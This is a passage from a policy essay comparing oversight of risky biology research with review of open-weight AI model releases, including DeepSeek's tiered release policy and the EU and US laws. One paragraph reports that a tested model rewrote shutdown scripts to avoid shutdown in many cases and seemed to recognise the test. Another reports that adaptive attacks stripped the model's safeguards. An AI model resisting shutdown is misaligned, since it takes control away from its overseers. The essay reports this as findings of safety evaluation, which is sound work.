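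Sharma and colleagues suggest that authors could tick a box to declare sensitive content, and that journals could publish abstracts openly but give detailed methods only to researchers who prove their identity. They think none of this needs new laws or a central authority. The tick box would take little effort and is worth trying. Restricting access to methods failed for the bird flu papers because no organisation would run the system, so it does seem to need some kind of authority.

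### Reviews that come too late

The editors' statement and the NSABB's bird flu review both applied to finished work. Since 2012 the rules have moved the main decision to the funding stage, when reviewers can still change the experiment. This works well for experiments intended to make a virus more contagious, because the scientists state that aim in their plans.

Reviewing proposals works less well for unexpected results. The Australian mousepox team was trying to control mouse populations, and a reviewer reading their proposal might have seen nothing wrong. If a federally funded team got a result like theirs today, it would have to stop and report it. That might prevent follow-up experiments, but the finding would already exist. The authors, their institution and an editor would decide whether to publish it, much as in 2001.

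Preprints have made late review weaker still. An editor who finds a manuscript alarming may discover that it has been online for a month.

### Scientists who report themselves

Under the 2014, 2024 and 2026 policies, a review begins when a scientist says one is needed. The scientist knows the experiment best but also has the most to lose from a delay. Gillum and colleagues cite research showing that senior, high-status scientists often resist safety requirements. Others may not notice a danger outside their own specialty.

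The 2026 policy adds a check by letting the national body audit up to 25% of negative attestations (statements that the research is not dangerous) each year. Even at the full rate, three out of four false statements would go unaudited. The clause also sets no minimum, so the body could audit none.

A one-in-four chance of an audit is a serious deterrent to a scientist who is thinking of lying, because the penalty can be five years without federal funds. The policy also ties compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses and lets whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf. A postdoc who knows that the laboratory's statement is false could therefore sue.

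The threat of losing funding does little about honest mistakes, and it may lead institutions to report too much. An institution can lose its funding over one scientist's violation, so it has a reason to declare any doubtful work potentially dangerous. If many institutions do this, the national body will spend its 90 days on routine work and have less time for the few proposals that need it.

### Private money and other countries

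The federal ban applies only to federally funded research. A university that takes federal money must also look for dangerous research that others pay for and report it to its main funder once a year, but the policy only encourages the university to stop that work. A company that takes no federal money does not have to report such research. According to the policy, ending it everywhere in the United States would take a new law, and an interagency group will look at options.

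Some institutions have closed part of the gap themselves. The University of California's *Dual Use Research of Concern and Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* (2025) applies to all research at its locations, whoever funds it. This shows that a wider rule is practical, at least for a large university with a compliance office.

The policy has less control over foreign research. It bars federal money for work in countries of concern and requires partners elsewhere to meet American standards, but it does not cover laboratories funded by other governments. Pannu, Palmer and colleagues (2022) noted in *Strengthen oversight of risky research on pathogens* that many countries lacked both awareness of the problem and structures for dealing with it. According to Sharma and colleagues, fewer than 25 countries had formal oversight of dual-use research. The horsepox team worked in Canada with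 a company's money, so the American ban would not have stopped them. Participants in the Reno workshop worried that strict rules would drive more research to places with weaker ones.

### Funders who review what they fund

The NIH's conflict of interest in the bird flu dispute was not unusual. Under the 2017 framework, the funder decided which proposals the panel saw and then whether to take its advice. As at a company that tests its own product, the staff may be careful and honest, but they have already decided that the work is worth doing. Some researchers therefore wanted an independent agency to decide on risky experiments, as Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported.

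The new review body only partly solves the problem. Its members must declare that they have no conflicts of interest, and the agencies will know their names. They will include laboratory scientists and specialists in security, ethics and public health. But the funding agencies set the body up, and it only makes recommendations. The agency that wants to fund the work still makes the final decision. It could overrule a warning, although the yearly report would make that more embarrassing than it was under the 2017 framework.

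The conflict of interest remains at the institutional level. Members of a university's review panel may have no personal stake in a project, but their employer receives part of the grant.

### Definitions that don't settle cases

Policymakers have had to choose each time between a list that anyone can apply and a description that covers new threats. The 2012 policy used a list, which missed too much. The 2026 policy replaces lists with a judgement about risk, and critics complained almost at once that nobody could tell what it covers. Lipsitch, who is now at Stanford and has long wanted stricter rules, told Reardon that the new policy's effects could range "from too permissive to too restrictive".

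The hardest line to draw is between banned research and research that needs review. The policy bans work with a "substantial risk" of one of the seven outcomes, and requires review if experts would expect such an outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". If virologists think an experiment has a 10% chance of making a virus easier to spread, that chance is certainly not trivial, and some people would call it substantial, but the policy gives no figure for either term. ASM (2026) calls the distinction ambiguous as written, and a scientist who gets it wrong risks severe penalties.

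The ban is uncertain because a footnote calls for reviewers to weigh potential harm against benefit when research would contribute to vaccines or treatments. Supporters of the bird flu studies claimed this kind of benefit. If reviewers follow the footnote, some work that looks banned may be allowed, and they will again weigh risks against benefits case by case, as the NSABB did in 2012.

Guidance with worked examples, which the practitioners in Reno asked for, would help more than another definition. The NSABB's split over Fouchier's paper suggests that no wording will settle every case, but a scientist with a tuberculosis project could at least use the examples to judge whether to expect a review.

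## Who reviews model releases

The American policy on risky biological research exempts purely computational work, so its reviewers will rarely see an AI model before someone publishes the weights. Other possible reviewers include a university's ethics board, a conference, an outside panel, the website that hosts the weights, the developer's own staff and a government. Most have little power to stop an open-weight release, and those with more power mostly look for catastrophic risks.

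### University ethics boards

Ethics boards can forbid a university study before it starts, but their job is to protect the people who take part. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) quotes American rules under which boards are not to consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Many boards therefore decline to review studies of algorithms. At Stanford, where Bernstein and colleagues work, most AI research goes ahead without a board's approval.

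Using other people's posts as training data rarely makes a model subject to ethics board review. *Ethics of Open Data* (2022) notes that boards generally don't cover collecting data without interacting with people, such as copying public social media posts. A university laboratory could probably train a model on the 4chan archive and upload the weights without asking its board, though it would need permission to run bots on the forum. Boards review more computer science than they used to, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021), partly because more of it involves people or their data. But *Pushing the Limits* (2026), a paper on computing's environmental damage, finds that computing research still gets no scrutiny unless something else about it, such as human data, triggers a review.

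Stanford tried to fill this gap by making some grants conditional on a second review. Researchers applying for a grant from one of its AI institutes had to describe their project's risks to society and what they would do about them. A panel from fields including medicine and philosophy discussed the risks with them, and the institute held back the money until the process was complete. In its first year the panel handled 41 proposals, and it went back to the applicants at least once on all of the large ones and 29% of the small ones.

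In a survey afterwards, 58% of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. They may have answered favorably because the process controlled their funding, but it does seem to have changed some projects with little burden. It could not have done much about a release like GPT-4chan, because the panel reviews plans before anyone knows how the model will behave, and it reaches only people who want that institute's money.

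### Conferences

In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work. Some authors took "broader impact" to mean benefits and others took it to mean risks, according to *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) by Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings together technology companies, universities and other groups. For 2021 the conference introduced a checklist that also covers reproducibility and research ethics.

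The Partnership made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work and discuss its consequences openly. Research leaders should review those consequences earlier and praise people who point out bad ones. Conferences and journals should have ordinary reviewers judge how well authors discuss the consequences, and have a separate panel decide whether a paper is too dangerous to publish in full. The panel could ask for redaction, a staged release, or code access limited to vetted people.

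Separating the two jobs makes sense because if reviewers reject papers for admitting serious risks, other authors will learn to admit less. The Partnership also warned the panel not to rely on the authors' own list of risks, advice that American biology policy only partly follows.

A conference can refuse a paper, which matters a great deal to a young academic, but it can't take back weights the team uploaded months earlier. People who don't want to publish a paper can ignore the conference. Kilcher, for example, announced his model in a video. A checklist may still prompt some people to think about release. Srikumar et al. (2022), in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research*, asked for more research into the effects of ethics review and more experiments with it, which suggests the field did not yet know how well such review worked.

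### An advisory board for AI

The Partnership also suggested that AI researchers consider creating a body like the NSABB, ideally before an incident comparable to the anthrax letters. It saw two problems with the NSABB as a model. The board belongs to one country, and because it reversed its advice on bird flu, nobody found out whether journals would have followed its first recommendation. To help reviewers, the Partnership proposed sorting AI research into risk levels, as biologists do with laboratories. Work would go into a higher level if, for example, it made some activity vastly more scalable or let a machine impersonate people. GPT-4chan did both, but the proposal would not have required Kilcher to consult the risk levels.

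Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, proposed a board to review researchers' requests for access to models. A developer would announce which models it was willing to share. Researchers would submit a two- or three-page proposal describing the study, the kind of access it needed and the risks. At least three reviewers, one of them from the developer, would discuss the proposal, and the board would recommend whether to grant access. The developer would make the final decision, and the public could see when it had overruled the board.

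Norms were supposed to grow out of many concrete decisions, as case law does. This seems more promising than agreeing on principles first, because it is easier to judge whether one laboratory should have one model for one study. The approach would have suited OPT-175B, since Meta's staff chose its recipients themselves. It would also have been a lot of work, because three reviewers for each of the 4,500 requests Meta received would have meant 13,500 reviews.

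Percy Liang and Rob Reich, two of the proposal's authors, circulated the statement about GPT-4chan five weeks after the proposal was published. The board they had in mind could not have prevented the bots, because deployment was outside its scope. It could not have prevented the release either, because a developer who wanted to give the weights to everyone would have had no reason to join.

### Websites that host models

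A hosting site can act against an individual who has no employer, grant or paper. Hugging Face did so when it blocked GPT-4chan, and it has had written content rules since August 2022. But a site usually acts after an upload, when people may already have copies, and it relies heavily on user complaints. The developer can also go to another site or use BitTorrent.

Hugging Face's rules may not cover models known to produce harmful output. The company openly hosts thousands of "uncensored" models, mostly because its policy allows them, not because it fails to detect them. It may reasonably think that most users of these models do no harm, but it also benefits when people come to its site to find them.

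### DeepSeek's policy of December 2026

The developer's own staff are in the best position to stop a release because they have the weights before anyone else. On 3 December 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will make release decisions. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that this is the first Chinese policy on frontier risks written specifically for open weights. DeepSeek gives away most of its weights under a very permissive licence and intends to continue, but not for every model.

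Hosted services and open-weight releases now need separate approvals. Downloaded weights don't include the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers, so the company will repeat the tests with those filters off before it releases any weights.

The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”* (赵, 2026). In each area, the testers ask what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. They then grade the model in that area by comparing it with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones.

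| Grade | The model's ability in the area | What DeepSeek requires before releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed ones | A red-line analysis, safeguards and the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | The committee's approval and a red-line analysis with a documented safety margin |

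A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek will not accept. DeepSeek's categories draw on a framework by Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek grades each area separately, regardless of a model's overall ranking, so a mediocre chatbot that is unusually good at hacking could still get an L3 for cyberattacks.

At L2, DeepSeek must prefer safeguards that keep working after release and consider releasing in stages, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. Its staff must also record the severity and likelihood of each harm, how uncertain they are, what the model adds to existing risk, and what it adds cumulatively. Recording the cumulative risk is a sensible response to the problem of many small additions. If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网's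 *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (2026) reports.

This is a more specific commitment than most open-weight developers have made. In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding which models to release, and noted that one company could freely publish a model that another considered too dangerous.

### A committee of employees

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. They come from the company's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and it may invite outside experts "when necessary", according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). Some of the people who decide whether to release a model will therefore be people who built it or are waiting to launch it. The NIH had a similar conflict of interest when its staff decided which of the projects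 it wanted to fund should go to a review panel.

DeepSeek keeps the teams that test models separate from the teams that release them. This should make it easier for testers to report bad results, but both groups still work for the same company. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, writes that it remains to be seen whether companies will strictly keep their own safety promises, especially when safety conflicts with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet had to show publicly that it would keep its promises in such a conflict.

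Outsiders will find it hard to judge the committee's work. In each new model's documentation, DeepSeek will name the risks it assessed, summarise the results and give its reasons for the release. But the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits, and according to ChinaTechNews, it doesn't promise to publish its full analysis of the safety margin. Readers will learn that the committee found a margin at L3, but perhaps not how wide it was or how many members disagreed. By contrast, the NSABB published its 12 to 6 vote on Fouchier's paper and the dissenters' reasons.

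The test without filters is also weaker than it sounds. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes it as a test without "service-level safeguards", so the model keeps its refusal training, which a user can remove by fine-tuning. None of the press accounts mentions DeepSeek testing its own model with this kind of fine-tuning, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Asking whether a model tends to misbehave has the same weakness, because someone with the weights can change its tendencies.

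DeepSeek commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) for a fee agreed in advance and had no power to revise or veto the findings. Concordia AI tested the model through an API, with and without extra guardrails. When testers adapted their attacks to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The extra guardrails recovered 18.2 to 47.3 points, but people who download the weights would not get that protection unless they added guardrails of their own.

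Concordia AI published the assessment in late November, about three months after DeepSeek released the model. That was too late to affect the release, though the assessment can inform the next one.

### A standard that rises with other releases

DeepSeek's grades depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the strongest open model scores 40 on a hacking test and the best closed model scores 70 (both figures are invented). A new model that scores 55 is an L2 and goes to the committee, which approves it. The strongest open model now scores 55, so the next model, at 54, is an L1 and doesn't need the committee's approval. If the best closed model then reaches 90, a model that scores 75 drops from L3 to L2. The models that score 54 and 75 get lighter checks than they would have earlier, only because the models they are compared with have improved.

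The reason for this design is that withholding a model weaker than one already public protects almost nobody. But the comparison can't show how dangerous the strongest open model is. DeepSeek's red lines are a fixed standard, but the policy calls for a red-line analysis only at L2 and above.

Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open models in every area it tested, so on these results DeepSeek could have graded the model L1 throughout. Yet the model beat human baselines on some biology tests and could help users find and exploit software flaws. Without guardrails, it also rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being shut down in 40% of the relevant cases, compared with 12% with guardrails. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test. These findings don't prove that the release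 was a mistake, but they would have given a committee something to discuss.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models whether their weights are open or closed. It excuses developers of open models from some paperwork unless the model poses a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers of systemic-risk models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can follow the voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Mistral had committed to it. The European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but if the weights are open, this would remove only the official copy.

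American states have passed narrower laws. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. It counts making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so it includes open-weight releases. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. A law in Illinois will add yearly independent audits from 2028, which partly addresses the problem of developers assessing themselves. These laws mainly require developers to plan, disclose and report, and a developer that complies doesn't need a regulator's permission to release a model.

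The federal government has used export controls against hosted models. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 required a licence to export the model to any foreign person (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Dutch officials had used similar reasoning when they told Fouchier to get a licence for his manuscript. Anthropic could not have shut off access to the model if it had already published the weights.

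In China, rules from 2023 cover public services built on both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues found that these rules focus on content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and deal less with testing for unexpected behaviour. The government could still stop a release. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials did not consider the risk from models such as DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 unacceptable. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI as well as security and control. Webster reads this as a sign that the government hasn't decided how to balance the two, and thinks that a cyber threat to China's own interests could lead it to favour control.

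Open weights have also benefited China by putting its technology into products around the world. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, Meinhardt et al. (2025) think government support played a substantial role in the development of China's open-weight models but may not last. For now, DeepSeek's own committee is a more visible check on its releases than the government is.

### The same weaknesses as in biology

Reviews in biology have tended to come too late, rely on scientists to report their own work, miss privately funded and foreign research, give funders a say over projects they fund, and use definitions that don't settle hard cases. The table compares reviewers of AI model releases on the same points.

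| Reviewer | Timing | Who reports the risk | Whom it misses | Who decides | What counts as harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University ethics board | Before the study | The researcher | Most work without human subjects | The researcher's own university | Harm to participants |
| Stanford's grant review | Before the grant | The applicant | Anyone who doesn't need the grant | The funder, with a panel's advice | Any harm to society |
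| Conference | After the work | The author | Anyone who doesn't submit a paper | The conference | Left largely to reviewers |
| Release board (2022 proposal) | Before access | The applicant | Developers who don't join | The developer, with the board's advice | Judged case by case |
| Hosting site | Usually after upload | Often other users | Files on other sites | The company that runs the site | Breach of its content rules |
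| DeepSeek's committee | Before release | DeepSeek's testers | Models graded L1, and other companies | Employees | Four grave risks |
| EU rules | Before and after release | The developer | Small models, for the most part | The developer, unless the Commission steps in | Mainly systemic risk |
| US state laws | Before and after release | The developer | Smaller developers and models | The developer | Catastrophic risk |
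| Chinese government | Whenever it chooses | Unclear | Foreign developers | Officials | Political content, and security risks it hasn't spelled out |

Late review is less of a problem for models than for manuscripts. When the NSABB read the bird flu papers, Fouchier had already described his result in Malta, so the board could only try to limit the details published. Nobody outside the company can misuse weights that are still only on the developer's disks, so a review the day before release can be fully effective if someone has the power to block it.

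Self-reporting is also easier to check for downloadable models than for viruses. To test a virologist's claim that a virus is harmless, another laboratory may have to grow it. Anyone with enough hardware can download a DeepSeek model and repeat the tests, so a developer that graded its models dishonestly would probably get caught. But this would happen after the release, when the only remedy left is to trust the company less next time.

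Oversight covers AI developers less well than it covers biologists. The American ban on dangerous experiments at least applies to every laboratory that takes federal money for them, and most academic virologists do. AI developers mostly spend their own money, so no funder has the same leverage over them.

### A small abusive model

Suppose someone repeats Kilcher's project today and fine-tunes a small model on abusive posts at home. If they work for themselves, have no grant and don't submit a conference paper, no university, company committee, funder or conference will review the release.

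The law doesn't cover them either. The state laws cover only very large models. In the EU, the Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose only if its training took more than about 10²³ calculations. GPT-J, which Kilcher started from, took about 1.5 × 10²², less than a sixth of that. Someone who fine-tunes a larger model normally takes on the original developer's duties only if the fine-tuning uses more than a third as much computing as the original training.

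DeepSeek's policy would probably not have caught GPT-4chan even if DeepSeek had made it. Racist abuse isn't a cyberattack, a weapon or a loss of control. It might count as harmful manipulation if the bots were persuasive, but GPT-4chan mostly produced crude posts. The comparison with stronger open models would also probably have put the model at L1.

That leaves the hosting site, which can remove the file but not copies people have already downloaded. Laws against harassment or incitement may also apply to whoever runs the bots, but they punish people for how they use a model, after others have been hurt.

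The thresholds sensibly direct a regulator's limited staff toward catastrophic risks, which are more serious than insulting output. But they also mean that a company must publish plans and assess risks for a very large model even if its output is polite, while an individual who releases a small model built to be abusive has to satisfy only the website that hosts it.

### The case against prior review

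It is impractical to close this gap by requiring a review before anyone publishes weights, because there are too many models. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generation models on Hugging Face in July 2025. Spending an hour on each, 100 full-time reviewers would have needed about a year to review them all. Most of that time would have gone to harmless adaptations of a few originals.

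Review is also a greater burden on independent researchers than on companies. A company can put seven employees on a committee, but the two researchers in Lahore who trained misaligned models would have had to find more reviewers than there were people on their team. American biologists may wait 90 days for an answer, which would be a long delay for a model that takes half a day to train. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that even its much milder recommendations would take up researchers' time and add to the work of already overstretched reviewers.

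Some of the other risks it raises apply to any review. Authors may hide serious risks to get approval. A written discussion of possible misuse can guide people who want to misuse the work. And a team that has passed a review may stop looking for problems, although the reviewers could easily have missed something. This false sense of security is especially harmful for open weights, since nobody can undo the release when a problem turns up.

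A second objection is that prior review concentrates power. Whoever sits on the board decides who may study or build on a technology, and companies with closed models would gain if the board held back their open competitors. Liang and colleagues thought the public would not trust a board dominated by developers, but that one without any might lose touch with reality. DeepSeek's policy could concentrate power in a milder way. As ChinaTechNews points out, if DeepSeek keeps its best models behind an API, foreign users who want to run a model themselves will have to use older or weaker ones.

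This is a good argument against giving a few companies a veto. It is less persuasive when a model would seriously help with a biological attack, because distributing power more widely then also lets more people start an epidemic. A developer can still let outsiders use and study such a model on its servers, though this leaves the developer in control.

The third objection is censorship. A government that can block a model for producing harmful text can decide that criticism of the government is harmful. China gives grounds for this concern. Its rules for AI services are most developed on political censorship and monitoring, and Webster notes that its open models have some political discipline built into their weights. The danger is smaller in a democracy, but people still disagree sincerely about where offensive opinion ends and abuse begins. The Partnership on AI expected such judgements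 to vary between individuals and cultures.

The objection is much weaker for weapons, since hardly anyone defends a right to publish working instructions for spreading smallpox, and testing whether a model can provide them doesn't depend on the tester's politics. Prior review is therefore easiest to justify for the grave risks that DeepSeek and the new laws already focus on. For a small abusive chat model, review would be expensive, easy to evade and open to political misuse, so the lack of a reviewer for such models is partly a consequence of not having a censor.
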